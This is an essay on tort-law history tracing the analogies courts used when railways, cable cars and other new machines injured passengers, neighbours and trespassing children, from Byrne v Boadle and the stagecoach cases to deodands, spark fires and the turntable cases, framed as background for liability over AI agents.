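# The analogies courts used when new autonomous machines first injured people, from railways to AI agents

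## How a court decides a case about a machine it has never seen

Claims over injuries from machines belong mostly to tort law, the branch of civil law that lets an injured person make someone else pay for the harm. In England and the United States, judges, rather than legislatures, built most of tort law, case by case. So when a new kind of machine first hurt someone, whether a railway engine, an elevator, a motor car, an aircraft on autopilot or a factory robot, the judge usually had no rule made for it. The judge applied a rule from some older thing that the machine resembled, and that choice often determined who paid. Courts are now doing the same with software that acts on its user's behalf.

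All these machines are autonomous in a loose sense: they move, or choose what to do, without continuous human control. It is a matter of degree. Donald Gifford, a law professor at the University of Maryland, separates two stages. As Gifford (2018), in *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions*, tells it, nineteenth-century machines replaced human and animal force, and the machines of this century are taking over the decisions that direct the force. Most real machines sit somewhere between. A locomotive had a crew, but the crew could not steer it and needed a long distance to stop it. The elevator may look like odd company for a driverless car, yet it went further than the locomotive. Early elevators had an operator, meaning a person in charge of the machine while it runs. Once push buttons replaced the operator, a passenger only named a floor, and the machinery did the starting, stopping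 and opening of doors with nobody in charge. (The word "robot" is a poor guide to any of this, since judges have mostly used it for something with no discretion at all, as Calo (2016) found in *Robots as Legal Metaphors*.)

### What the injured person has to prove

The usual claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff, the person who sues, has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, did less than a reasonably careful person would have done, and by that failure caused a real injury of a kind that money can compensate.

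When a machine runs without an operator, lack of care is usually the hardest thing to prove. If anyone was careless, the mistake was made earlier and somewhere else, perhaps by an inspector who skipped a cable or a designer who left out a brake. The plaintiff has to find that mistake, and the evidence tends to be in the defendant's records and its employees' memories.

Under strict liability, the plaintiff must prove that something the defendant is responsible for caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Having been careful is no defence. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's carelessness at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A pedestrian hit by a delivery driver must still prove that the driver was careless, but can collect from the company, which has more money.

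Product liability, largely a creation of the twentieth century, lets an injured person sue a product's makers and sellers. The plaintiff has to show a defect in the product's manufacture, design or warnings. Before courts developed product liability, a person hurt by a defective product usually needed privity, a direct contract with whoever they wanted to sue, and almost nobody had one with the manufacturer. American lawyers often call product liability "strict", but Gifford describes courts gradually returning to tests of fault.

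### The barrel of flour

On 18 July 1863 Joseph Byrne, a Liverpool cork manufacturer, was walking past the shop of a flour dealer named Abel Boadle when a barrel of flour fell from the floor above and hit him on the shoulder. The accident left Byrne permanently lame, and he sued for £700, blaming Boadle's workmen. *The Law of Falling Objects* (Webb, 2007) reconstructs the case from law reports and newspapers.

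No one could say why the barrel fell. One witness saw it falling but did not know the cause. Another did not think anyone was lowering it by rope, but was not sure. The Liverpool judge held that there was no evidence of negligence to put to a jury and dismissed his claim, after having the jury set damages at £50 in case a higher court disagreed.

The English Reports' *Byrne v. Boadle* records the argument in the Court of Exchequer in London. Boadle's barrister, Charles Russell, argued that there was no proof of negligence unless the accident itself was evidence of it. Chief Baron Pollock, the senior judge, answered that in some cases one could say *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", and that this seemed to be one. He noted that courts had already treated a railway collision as evidence of negligence without further proof.

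Russell reasonably replied that the railway cases involved two trains of one company meeting on one line, where somebody must have blundered. The stagecoach cases, he said, depended on a contract, because the owner had promised his passengers a safe vehicle but had promised passers-by nothing. All four judges nevertheless found for Byrne. Pollock reasoned that barrels do not fall out of warehouses if people take care, and that Boadle had custody of this one and was responsible for the servants who handled it. He thought it "preposterous" to make the victim call the warehouse's own workers to prove their carelessness. Baron Bramwell had made a similar point during argument, saying that the defendant knew how the accident happened and had chosen not to tell the jury.

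Lawyers turned Pollock's passing remark, "res ipsa loquitur", into the name of a doctrine, though the Latin is not in his judgment. The doctrine is an inference of negligence from the accident itself, where such accidents do not normally happen if people take care. A defendant who can show an innocent cause still wins, so the doctrine is not strict liability. Webb reports that in 2005 most American states let the jury draw or decline the inference, while others required a verdict for the plaintiff unless the defendant produced some answer.

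Webb also found that four of the six cases raised in the argument concerned passengers of common carriers, businesses that transport the public for hire and owe passengers more than ordinary care. So the judges applied a rule that courts had developed for coaches and trains to a very old kind of accident, something falling on a man's head.

The doctrine is harder to apply to new machines because it depends on knowing what normally happens. Everyone in the courtroom knew how barrels behave, but a judge facing the first accident of its kind has no such experience. The defendant can also say, sometimes truthfully, that the machine is new and that careful people do not yet know all the ways it fails.

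### Reasoning from the older case

Pollock reasoned by analogy when he moved from trains to barrels. A court reasons by analogy when it applies the rule for an older thing to a new one because the two are alike in a respect that matters. The standard account, Edward Levi's *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949), describes three steps. The judge sees a likeness between an earlier case and the present one, states the rule in the earlier case, and applies that rule to the present case.

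The Berkman Klein Center's *legal reasoning*, a Harvard teaching page, uses a theft on a steamboat as an example. Someone stole a passenger's valuables from his rented cabin. Neither the passenger nor the boat's owner had been careless, so under negligence the passenger would have lost. The passenger compared the steamboat to an inn, because innkeepers were strictly liable when thieves robbed their guests. The owner compared it to a railway sleeping car with open berths, because railway companies were not strictly liable for thefts there. The New York court called the steamer "for all practical purposes, a floating inn", and the owner paid.

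Each side in that dispute could cite an older case that really was similar. The court chose between them by looking at the reason for the innkeeper's rule. Guests had to trust their host while surrounded by people tempted to rob them, and so did passengers on a boat. More generally, two things are alike only for the purpose of a particular legal question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* gives the example of a knife, which is like a gun if the question is about weapons and like a teaspoon if the question is about what goes on a table.

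Levi thought the key step was choosing the likeness, and he acknowledged that this leaves judges much freedom. A later judge need not accept the earlier judge's view of which facts mattered, so the rule shifts a little each time someone applies it. His main illustration was the slow extension of manufacturers' liability to people who had bought nothing from them. He called such reasoning imperfect by ordinary logical standards. Lloyd Weinreb's *Legal Reason* (2005) disagrees and defends analogy as the same valid reasoning that everyone uses in daily life. This disagreement matters less for predicting cases than it seems, because in both accounts the judge must first see the likeness.

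The choice of analogy can strongly affect how a court rules, as cases about email show. In the United States the police generally need a warrant to open a sealed letter, but anyone who handles a postcard can read it, so its sender cannot expect privacy. The Justice Department argued that email was like a postcard, and Calo notes that some courts agreed and reduced the constitutional protection of email accordingly. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), agents had obtained about 27,000 of a businessman's emails from his internet provider without a warrant. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, likened email to a letter or a phone call and the provider to a post office, and from there took only a few lines to conclude that the agents had needed a warrant. The court did not overturn Warshak's conviction on that ground, however, because the agents had relied in good faith on a statute.

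Some evidence suggests that a comparison can sway people without their noticing. Calo describes an experiment by Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky, who gave 485 people a description of a city with rising crime. When the text called crime a wild beast, 74 percent of the proposed remedies were more enforcement, compared with 56 percent when it called crime a virus. These were lay readers who saw only one text, though, and a judge hears from two opposing lawyers. Levi regarded that as the safeguard of the whole method because each side brings its own example, so if the court treats different things as alike, someone has at least pointed out the differences.

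### What a judge in 1830 had to compare with

When the first passenger railways opened, tort law was a thin subject. Gifford collects the reasons why so few injured people sued. Most accidents happened among family and friends, liability insurance did not exist in the United States, and until the 1840s or later the plaintiff could not testify in his own case. Most legal historians, he writes, think that liability for accidents was then broadly strict, but he grants that the label is a later one. Lawyers of the time argued over which form of claim to file. What they did have was a stock of rules about particular dangers:

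- A carrier of goods paid for loss or damage almost whatever the cause, except for acts of God and of the king's enemies. A carrier of passengers had to take very great care of them but did not guarantee their safety.
- A master paid for harm that his servant did through carelessness in the master's work. He generally did not pay if the servant did the harm deliberately, for reasons of his own.
- The owner of a domestic animal, such as a dog or a horse, paid for a bite or a kick if he knew that this particular animal was vicious. Otherwise the victim had to show that he had been careless in handling it.
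- The keeper of a wild animal, such as a bear, paid for the injuries it caused, however well he had caged it.
- Fire had once been close to the wild animal: by old English custom a householder answered for a fire that spread from his property. By 1830 a statute had softened this in England, American courts generally asked for proof of carelessness, and the owner of an accidental fire could often escape.
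- A nuisance was an activity or condition that seriously interfered with a neighbour's use of land, through smoke or noise for instance, or that obstructed or endangered a public road. Care in running it was not normally an answer.
- Someone who set a hidden trap that could maim had to pay even a trespasser, if he gave no warning. In *Bird v Holbrook* (1828) an English court held a man liable for the spring gun he had hidden in his walled garden, which shot a youth who had climbed in after a stray peahen.

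The spring gun is the only machine on the list, and it injured people with no operator present. Courts dealt with it by looking back to the man who set it. Only the servant and the animals do anything like choosing, and the rules for them differ. With a servant, the court asked whether he had been careless. That question makes no sense for an animal, so the court asked what kind of animal it was and what its keeper knew. A lawyer for an injured stranger would therefore much rather have the new machine treated as a bear than as a dog, while the owner's lawyer would want it treated as a dog.

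### When a rule is settled

An analogy does not bind anyone at first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes it from precedent, an earlier decision on the same point of law that lower courts must follow. A lawyer whose analogy fails in one case may raise it again in another, and Levi describes ideas that courts first rejected and later adopted, after society had accepted them. In the United States, each state's courts make their own tort law, so Ohio courts may reject an analogy that New York courts accept.

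A rule is settled when most appellate courts apply it without arguing again about the analogy. It need not be permanent. Levi thought that courts first search for the right word for a legal category, then more or less fix on one, and that the category finally breaks down when it no longer fits the cases.

An out-of-court settlement does not settle the law. The parties agree on a sum, the plaintiff drops the claim, and no judge rules on the legal question, so the next court has no precedent to follow. A jury verdict also does little to clarify the law if the two sides disagreed only about what happened. Injured people can therefore be compensated for years without the rule becoming any clearer. Payments can also depart from the rule. Gifford reports that American insurers and lawyers have long used formulas to resolve routine car accident claims, sometimes paying people who might have lost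 under a strict application of tort law.

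## Railway passengers: the train as a faster stagecoach, 1830s to 1870s

When a train injured one of its passengers, the stagecoach was an obvious comparison for judges, since it had long carried paying travellers. Courts in both countries treated the train as a coach with very little dispute. For some forty years, though, they argued over whether a carrier should be liable for injury to a passenger as it was for damage to a parcel, almost whatever the cause.

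### The rule for coaches

The law of coach passengers was fairly new when the railways opened. In *Ingalls v. Bills* (1845), Justice Hubbard, writing for the highest court of Massachusetts, searched the English reports and found no passenger's suit against a coach owner before 1791. Suits over lost goods were about a century older. In *Aston v Heaven* (1797), an injured passenger asked for the strict rule that protected goods. Chief Justice Eyre refused because he thought the two kinds of case totally unlike, and held that a passenger could claim only for negligence.

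*Christie v Griggs* (1809) supplied the wording that later judges repeated. An axle snapped as a coach went down a slight dip where a gutter crossed the road, and a passenger fell from the roof. The driver had done nothing wrong, so the jury had only the coach to consider. Sir James Mansfield told them that the owner did not guarantee a passenger's safety, but promised to provide for it "as far as human care and foresight could go". If the axle was sound as far as anyone could see, the passenger had no remedy.

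Mansfield also thought the passenger needed to prove only, to begin with, that he had got on the coach, that there had been an accident and that it had hurt him. The owner then had to answer that case. Thirty years later the U.S. Supreme Court adopted both parts of *Christie* in *Stokes v. Saltonstall* (1839). At the last change of horses, the passengers thought their driver was drunk. Francis Saltonstall complained to the agent, who blamed the driver's manner on a freezing night at work. Some miles on, in broad daylight on a level road, the coach struck a ridge. Saltonstall jumped out, and as his wife tried to follow, the coach fell on her and broke her hip. The driver told another traveller afterwards that he had upset fifty coaches.

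The jury awarded $7,130 and the Supreme Court upheld the award. The overturning was *prima facie* evidence of negligence, meaning evidence that is sufficient unless the other side rebuts it. The owner had to show that the driver was competent and had acted with the utmost prudence, and was liable for even the slightest negligence. The trial court justified the presumption of negligence in *Saltonstall et ux. v. Stockton et al* (1838) by reasoning that reasonable skill and proper care will carry a traveller safely, so an injury suggests that someone failed to use them. Pollock reasoned the same way about the barrel of flour 25 years later.

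Mrs Saltonstall's driver was at fault, but nobody seemed to be at fault for Henry Ingalls's injury, which made his case harder. Thompson's *The Law of Carriers of Passengers* (1880) reprints the trial evidence. On 23 September 1841 Ingalls took a roof seat on a coach from Boston to Cambridge. The coach was moving at a moderate speed and had hit nothing when the rear axle broke. He jumped to the pavement and badly injured his left arm. The iron had an internal flaw about three-eighths of an inch long and just wide enough for the point of a fine needle. A quarter of an inch of sound metal surrounded the flaw, so no outside inspection could have found it.

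The trial judge told the jury that a coach had to actually be roadworthy, not just look it, and Ingalls won. The higher court ordered a new trial. Hubbard held that the owner is liable for any defect that "the most careful and thorough examination" would have revealed, and that the passenger bears the loss from any other defect. The Vermont court adopted this rule in *Hadley v. Cross* (1861).

### From the road to the rails

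Nine days after Ingalls jumped, a train from London to Brighton crashed in a cutting near Haywards Heath. *Copyhold Cutting Train Crash*, an adaptation of the official report, states that the train had two engines and 97 people aboard. The crash killed both firemen and two passengers, the servants of a Dr Carpue. It also injured Carpue, who sued. The Sussex Advertiser covered the trial before Lord Denman in December 1842.

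According to the New York opinion in *Holbrook v. Utica & Schenectady Railroad*, Denman told the jury in *Carpue v London and Brighton Railway*, reported in 1844, that they had to be satisfied the company had been negligent. But because the company had exclusive management of both the machinery and the railway, they could presume a want of care unless it gave some explanation. This was the coach presumption, and it suited railways better than coaches. A coach owner did not look after the road and could often blame its condition, as the owner in *Stokes* had blamed ice, whereas a railway company owned the track as well as the train. An Illinois court took the same approach in *The Galena and Chicago Union Railroad Company v. Yarwood*, where a railroad passenger needed only to show an injury before the carrier had to answer for it.

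Courts also applied the stagecoach standard of care to railways, and made it stricter. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Philadelphia and Reading Railroad Company v. Derby*, Elias Derby, the president of another railroad and a shareholder in the Philadelphia and Reading, was riding free in a small engine as the guest of the company's president. An official had ordered the line kept clear for them. Jones, the conductor of another engine, said he would go anyway and take the responsibility, and he met Derby's engine on his way back. Derby jumped and fell, and a jury awarded him $3,000 for his injuries.

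The company argued that Derby was a guest rather than a paying passenger, and that Jones had disobeyed orders. Justice Grier, writing for the court in February 1853 (lawyers cite the case by its December 1852 term), rejected both arguments. He answered the second by comparing the company to a coachman's master. A master who tells his coachman to drive slowly is still liable if the coachman drives fast and hits someone, because the master entrusted him with the carriage. Grier thought this reasoning applied even more strongly to locomotives, because employees' negligence caused a large share of railway accidents and most victims would get nothing if disobedience were a defence. On free travel, he wrote that anyone carrying people by "the powerful but dangerous agency of steam" owed them the greatest possible care, whether or not they had paid.

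Carriers owed passengers the highest degree of care, which the lawyers in *Stokes* defined by quoting Joseph Story's treatise as "the utmost care and diligence of very cautious persons". This is still a negligence standard, since a carrier who meets it is not liable. But the precautions such a person would take depend on the machine, so the train's speed began to matter.

In *Hegeman v. the W. R.R. Corp* (1855), Chief Judge Gardiner reasoned that inspecting the outside of the axle and relying on the coachbuilder's good reputation would satisfy a cautious person if the vehicle travelled at six to eight miles an hour. No reasonable person would accept the same checks for a much heavier vehicle travelling at thirty, forty or fifty. He said that would be like putting a farm chain and a warship's cable through the same tests because both are chains.

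The axle in *Hegeman* had a hidden flaw, as in *Ingalls*, but there was a simple test for such flaws, which was to bend the iron after the axle was forged and before the wheel was fitted. The railroad had bought the car from one firm, which had bought the axle from another, and no one had done the test. Gardiner and four colleagues held the railroad liable because a passenger was entitled to a good vehicle, and a maker's reputation was no substitute for one. Judges Marvin and Denio dissented, arguing that the axle maker was an independent business and that a buyer should not answer for carelessness he could not detect in the finished axle. Their objection has some force, but if it had prevailed, the passenger could have sued only the maker, and the privity requirement was an obstacle to that.

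### The case for treating people like parcels

Passengers' lawyers had a reasonable argument for a simpler rule. A railway had to pay for a crate it smashed even if it had been careful, so they argued that a passenger on the same train deserved at least as much protection. Defendants' lawyers and judges responded by asking why the law protected crates this way and whether each reason also applied to passengers.

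- **Custody.** The owner of goods hands them over and sees nothing more of them. A passenger goes along and, in Hubbard's view, can look after himself.
- **Dishonesty.** A carrier could steal goods, or arrange for robbers to do it, and the owner could never prove it. Simon Greenleaf was one of the coach owners' lawyers in *Ingalls*, and his working notes survive. Greenleaf, in *Cases as to Passenger Carriers*, wrote that with passengers there was no danger of collusion with robbers, nothing to defraud anyone of, and no motive for a breach of trust.
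- **Price.** Greenleaf also noted that the carrier could not know the value of his risk beforehand or protect himself by insurance. Nobody declares what his leg is worth when he buys a ticket.
- **The vehicle.** A shipowner answered to the owners of cargo if his ship was not seaworthy, and one English judge, in *Sharp v Grey* (1833), had said that a coach must be roadworthy on the same principle. Hubbard replied that this held only for goods. No one had shown him a case of a passenger suing a shipowner on that ground.
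- **Other people's work.** Many craftsmen made the parts of one coach. A guarantee would make the owner answer for all of them, though he controlled none.

The points about dishonesty and price seem to me the strongest, and they explain most of the goods rule.

Custody is the weakest of the five, at least on a railway. Ingalls and Mrs Saltonstall could see trouble coming and jump, but a passenger on a train moving at forty miles an hour could do very little to protect himself. The presumption of negligence partly made up for this by sparing him from having to prove what he had no means of seeing. The goods rule helped the owner of a crate largely in the same way.

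The U.S. Supreme Court considered the custody point on its own in *Boyce v. Anderson* (1829). A steamboat on the Mississippi had caught fire and put its passengers ashore, among them four enslaved people. Another steamboat sent its small boat to fetch them, but the boat overturned and the four drowned. Boyce, who owned them, sued for their value under the goods rule, and there was evidence that the second steamboat had started its engines too soon. The law treated these people as property that could be priced and stolen, so the reasons Greenleaf later listed largely supported the goods rule.

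Chief Justice Marshall classed the enslaved people who died with passengers rather than goods. He wrote that a slave had a will and feelings, and that a carrier could not stow him away like a package or control him like a bale. The steamboat's owners were therefore liable only for negligence, and Boyce lost. Recognising the dead as human beings reduced what the carrier owed for them, and Boyce's claim as their owner was the only one before the court. Marshall added that the strict rule for carriers should not be extended to new cases at all, which suggests that he distrusted the rule as much as the comparison with goods. Ten years later the court in *Stokes* confined *Boyce* to its facts, because Marshall had required only ordinary care and free passengers were entitled to more.

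### New York tries a guarantee

The argument for a guarantee succeeded once, in New York, in *Alden v. the New York Cent. R.R. Co* (1862). The axle had a crack that no one could have found without taking off the wheel. Judge Gould admitted that *Hegeman* had always been unsatisfactory, since it was hard to see what the railroad there had done carelessly. He preferred *Sharp v Grey*, where a coach passenger had kept a £500 verdict over a crack hidden under wooden strips. He concluded that a carrier must supply a roadworthy vehicle "in every event". He conceded that this rule might seem harsh, but reasoned that it was plain and easy to apply, that everyone would know where they stood, and that it would probably cost carriers no more than fighting over negligence in front of juries. All the judges agreed.

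Gould's practical argument was stronger than the precedent he relied on, *Sharp*. Seventeen years earlier, Hubbard had pointed out that the judges in *Sharp* did not all say the same thing, and that the trial judge had left the jury to decide whether the owner had been vigilant enough. Greenleaf's notes record that only one of the judges used the comparison with a ship.

The English courts soon took the same view. In *Readhead v. The Midland Railway Company* (1867), a passenger argued in the Queen's Bench Division that the railway owed him a guarantee, and lost. The Exchequer Chamber unanimously upheld the decision on appeal in 1869. Alexi's *The duty of railways to passengers* reproduces the rule that the company contracts to take care, including using skill and foresight, but does not warrant against defects that no skill, care or foresight could have detected. Justice Smith, for the appeal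 court, examined *Sharp* at length, found that its facts did not raise the question, and disagreed with *Alden*.

New York's judges then had to decide how far to extend *Alden*. Early on a very cold morning in January 1864, a rail broke under a train near Brockport, and Stephen McPadden sued. The leading opinion in *McPadden v. the New York Cen. R.R. Co* (1871) called *Alden* a departure from every earlier decision in either country. It kept *Alden* for the train, including the engine, but refused to apply it to the track, so for a while New York passengers had something close to a guarantee of the train but not of the rails. The opinion reasoned that a guarantee of the rails would also have to cover bridges, masonry and signals, and that railroads, already liable for their employees' carelessness, would then in effect insure every passenger. Another judge insisted that *Alden* had been about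 negligence all along.

The same opinion gave a policy reason, that railroads were great public improvements and travellers knowingly accepted some risk. This fits part of Gifford's account. He argues that steam locomotives pushed American tort law from strict liability to negligence, chiefly because machines made injuries so much worse, which raised industry's costs, and because people thought the machines so useful. The timing fits passenger cases less well, because Eyre had already applied negligence to passengers' claims in 1797, before passenger railways existed, and the railways inherited the rule.

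### One broken wheel

Suppose a railway carriage wheel breaks at thirty miles an hour because of a flaw inside the iron. A passenger breaks her leg, which costs her $3,000, and the crash destroys her trunk, worth $50. Under the coach rule, once she proves that she was on the train and that the broken wheel injured her, the company must explain the accident. Its inspectors and the wheel's maker convince the jury that no test then known would have found the flaw. She recovers nothing for her leg, but the company must still pay for the trunk, because New York decisions that Hubbard cited with approval made carriers insurers of baggage.

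If the maker could have found the flaw by a known test before the wheel left the workshop, the result depends on the court.

| Rule | No test could find the flaw | The maker's test could have found it |
|---|---|---|
| Goods (her trunk) | Company pays | Company pays |
| *Ingalls*, as the *Hegeman* dissenters read it | Passenger bears the loss | Passenger bears the loss |
| *Hegeman* | Passenger bears the loss | Company pays |
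| *Alden* | Company pays | Company pays |
| *Readhead* | Passenger bears the loss | Company pays, on the wording of the rule |

In Kansas City, the grip that held a cable car to the running cable under the street snapped at the shank near the top of a steep hill. The car slid backwards on frosty rails into another car at the bottom. In *Carter v. Kansas City Cable Ry. Co.* (1890), Judge Philips gave the jury the railway rule without discussing whether a cable car was a railway. Other courts were treating elevators the same way. The company owed the highest care and the injury raised a presumption against it, but it was not liable for a flaw that its tests could not reveal.

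The machine's newness helped the company. Cable roads were recent, Philips said, and engineers were still experimenting with them, so the law required only the best equipment that the company knew of or could obtain. A few months after the accident, one of its mechanics devised a way to prevent such accidents. This invention did not count against the company unless diligence would have discovered it before the grip broke.

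## Railways and everyone else: guilty objects, fire, traps and fellow servants, 1830s to 1910s

The stagecoach was a good comparison when the injured person was a passenger. But trains also ran over people on the line, set fire to farms, maimed children who played on railway land, and killed the railways' own workers. In Britain between 1872 and 1875, about 1,300 people died and more than 4,000 were injured on the railways every year, according to Oliphant (2014) in *Tort Law, Risk, and Technological Innovation in England*. Over half of these casualties were employees. People who were not passengers had no passenger's contract, so judges and juries found a different comparison for each group. Over the century they compared the locomotive, or the business of running it, to a cursed object, a tiger, a baited trap and a gentleman's household.

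### The engine as the guilty object

When someone died suddenly in England, a coroner held an inquest with a local jury. For centuries that jury could declare the thing that had caused the death a deodand, from the Latin for something that must be given to God. The owner then forfeited it, or its value, to the Crown, and nobody had to show that the owner had been careless. Kirton-Darling, in *Searching for pigeons in the belfry*, describes the death of William le Cupere, a Bedford man who climbed into a church belfry after two pigeons in 1272, fell through an opening and died the next day. The jury declared his ladder a deodand and valued it at sixpence, although he had already left it when he fell.

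By the nineteenth century the rules were intricate. Lord Campbell explained them to the House of Lords in 1845, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. If a man fell while climbing the wheel of a stationary waggon, the owner lost only the wheel. If the waggon was moving, the owner lost the waggon, the horses and the load. If a stranger took someone's sword without permission and killed with it, the innocent owner lost the sword.

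The penalty depended on the object's value, so it was small for a ladder but could be large for a train. The first recorded railway deodand, in 1833, was £2, imposed on one of three wagons of sand that had killed a girl named Jane Hazell. According to a legal magazine quoted by Kirton-Darling, awards rose in 1840 to £500, then £800, then £2,000.

On Christmas Eve 1841 a Great Western train ran into a landslip in Sonning Cutting, near Reading. The company had put the third-class carriages close to the engine, and the heavy goods that made up most of the train crushed them. Nine people died, by Kirton-Darling's count. The jury attached "great blame" to the company and, despite the coroner's reluctance, levied a deodand of £1,000. The Times reported that friends of the dead would get £100 each. They seem to have petitioned the lord of the manor, a Mr Palmer, who might be entitled to such forfeits.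 Palmer wrote to the paper that his right to the money was questionable. The company's accounts show no payment to him, only hospital bills for the injured.

Juries had by then changed the purpose of the deodand. Campbell complained that they imposed one only when they thought the owner negligent, though in law it had nothing to do with blame. They also used it to express disapproval of a kind of machine. In 1840 Sir George Cayley's steam road carriage struck a bank in London to avoid running over a boy, went out of control and ran into a silversmith's shop. Wadeson, who was guiding it, died of his injuries. The Spectator reported that the jury set a deodand of £10 to show that it "disapproved, as dangerous, of the use of such carriages" on ordinary roads.

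Few of the large awards survived, because the companies challenged them in the Court of Queen's Bench, which usually found a technical fault. Thomas Wakley, a coroner and member of Parliament, took advice from the Attorney-General to make sure an award of £2,000 would stand, but the court still overturned it.

Bereaved families could not sue instead, because under English law the right to claim died with the victim. According to Hansard, Campbell told the Lords that a passenger whose leg was broken by a railway's carelessness could recover damages, but if he was killed his relatives got nothing. Campbell had said he would not abolish deodands unless families could sue, and he introduced bills for both changes together. Hansard's *House Of Commons* for 11 August 1846 records that one member, J. S. Wortley, objected that deodands were the only cheap and ready compensation the poor had. The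 government replied that a deodand depended on the value of the instrument rather than the extent of the injury. The Commons defeated Wortley's amendment by 51 votes to 6.

Queen Victoria approved the abolition of deodands on 18 August, and the Fatal Accidents Act, often called Lord Campbell's Act, came into effect eight days later. Families could now sue, but they had to prove negligence in a civil court and show how much money the death had cost them, which many poor people could not do. Kirton-Darling cites evidence that railway interests lobbied for the end of deodands. But Campbell had heard that railway companies would also resist his replacement in the Commons, where one company alone could muster eighty votes.

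### Sparks and the tiger

Neighbours had a better starting point than bystanders, because the law already made people pay for nuisances and for wild animals, however careful they had been. In the first big case, *R v Pease* (1832), directors and enginemen of the Stockton and Darlington Railway faced a criminal charge of public nuisance because their engines had terrified horses on the Yarm turnpike beside the line, making them bolt and overturn carriages. *Railway Sparks* (Wilde, 2019) describes how they escaped the charge. The company's solicitor had put a clause in its Act of Parliament expressly allowing steam engines, and Mr Justice Parke reasoned that no one could run a railway without doing some harm, so Parliament must have thought the harm worth accepting. If a statute allowed a locomotive, it no longer mattered much whether the locomotive resembled a nuisance.

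Fire did far more damage. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel told a House of Lords committee in 1836 that engines often set fire to haystacks, and that the companies found it worthwhile to pay the owners and "keep it quiet". Engineers already had a partial remedy in the spark arrestor, a wire mesh in or over the chimney, but it obstructed the draught and weakened the engine, so the committee did not want to make it compulsory. It recommended that companies be made to pay for fires through a quick and cheap procedure, which would give them a reason to invent something better. Parliament did not pass such a law until 1905.

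In *Aldridge v Great Western Railway* (1841), a case about a burned stack of beans, the Court of Common Pleas required proof of negligence. Mr Justice Maule suggested, however, that the fire itself might be evidence of negligence, and cited the broken coach axle in *Christie v Griggs* as an analogy. In *Piggot v Eastern Counties Railway* (1846), the same court called the steam engine an agent of "an extremely dangerous and unruly character" and likened spark arrestors to muzzles on dangerous animals. For the next decade or so, companies that ran engines without spark arrestors could expect to lose.

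The muzzle comparison did not help a landowner once the company had taken precautions against sparks. When sparks from the Taff Vale Railway burned eight acres of Welsh woodland, everyone accepted that the company had done everything practicable to make the engine safe. The landowner's lawyers therefore compared the engine to a tiger, to argue that the company was liable however careful it had been. Baron Bramwell, the judge, agreed in 1858. He thought that using an engine that regularly started fires despite every precaution was itself blameworthy, and that Parliament could not have meant to let a company throw lighted coals onto other people's land.

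The appeal court reversed him in *Vaughan v The Taff Vale Railway Company* (1860). It held that a company with Parliament's authority to use locomotives was not liable for sparks if it had taken every precaution that science could suggest and had managed the engine carefully. Bramwell kept to his view, and in *Bamford v Turnley* (1862), a case on another subject, he rejected the idea that public benefit excuses private loss. He argued that a railway benefits the public only if those who gain from it gain enough to compensate those who lose, including the owners of any woods it burns.

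The reasoning behind the tiger analogy soon returned in *Rylands v Fletcher*, where a reservoir leaked and flooded a neighbour's mine, though its owner had not personally been careless. Mr Justice Blackburn held in 1866 that anyone who brings onto his land and keeps there a thing likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". The House of Lords upheld the result in 1868. That year, in *Jones v Festiniog Railway*, Blackburn applied the principle to an engine whose sparks had burned a haystack, and the company had to pay.

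The Festiniog company lost because, unusually, Parliament had not authorised it to use steam. Almost all lines were authorised, and their owners were liable for fires caused by sparks only if negligence was proved. Wilde found that companies then gradually persuaded courts that a careful railway could do without spark arrestors, which weakened the negligence standard. The Railway Fires Act of 1905 made companies pay for burned crops and farmland without proof of fault, but only up to £100.

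### One fire, two buildings

Railroad sparks led to lawsuits in America too, where courts also had to decide how far a fire could spread before the company was no longer liable. In July 1854 a New York Central engine, through the company's negligence, set fire to the railroad's own woodshed in Syracuse. The fire spread 130 feet to Ryan's house and destroyed it. In *Ryan v. New York Central* (1866) Judge Ward Hunt of New York's highest court held that the loss of the shed was the natural result of the negligence but that the loss of the house was too remote. Once a fire spread, he reasoned, its course depended on heat, wind and the state of other people's buildings. He thought that no amount of care could protect a company from liability for all the damage, and that no private fortune could cover it. He added that an owner could insure his own house, but the railroad could not insure its neighbours'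 houses.

Massachusetts had dealt with both points long before. A statute of 1840 made railroads pay for any fire their engines started, even if they had been careful, and gave them the legal right to insure property along the line. In *Hart v. Western Railroad* (1847), an engine set fire to a shop, and the wind carried the fire across the street to Hart's house. Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw applied the statute and made the railroad pay for the house. He thought this was fair because railroads made large profits from a business that inevitably put other people's property at risk.

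Other states passed similar laws. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld Missouri's in *St. Louis and San Francisco Railway v. Mathews* (1897), where Justice Horace Gray went back to the old English custom that a householder was liable for damage from his own fire. Most courts outside New York also rejected Hunt's limit on liability and asked a jury whether the spread had been foreseeable. Legislatures in much of the United States thus revived an analogy that judges had largely abandoned by 1830, and American farmers were better off than English ones for decades.

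### The turntable as a baited trap

A turntable is a revolving platform that railway workers use to turn an engine round. It takes little force to move, so children can ride it like a roundabout. In 1869 Henry Stout, aged six, went with two other boys to play on one in Blair, Nebraska, a settlement of perhaps 150 people. The turntable was unguarded and unlocked, and its latch was broken. Two of the boys started turning it, and as Henry tried to climb on, his foot caught between the platform's rail and the track's.

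Stout was a trespasser, and a landowner generally had only a duty not to injure trespassers on purpose. But he won $7,500, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *Sioux City and Pacific Railroad v. Stout* (1873). Ward Hunt, who had ruled against Ryan seven years earlier and had since joined the court, wrote the opinion. He relied on an English case, *Lynch v Nurdin* (1841), in which a carter had left his horse and cart unattended in the street and a child who climbed on was hurt. A lock on the turntable would have cost very little, and one of the company's employees had seen boys there before and told them to leave, so a jury could find that the company should have expected more boys to come.

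The more famous comparison came two years later, from Minnesota. In *Keffe v. Milwaukee and St. Paul Railway* (1875) the judge began with the rule that a man could not set traps baited with strong-smelling meat on his land to lure his neighbour's dogs to their deaths. He reasoned that it would be barbarous to protect the dog and not the child, since a child's instinct to play with the turntable was just as strong. The comparison resembles the spring gun in *Bird v Holbrook*, but it has an obvious weakness, because a man who hides a gun or baits a trap means it to catch something, and the railroad had put the turntable there to turn engines.

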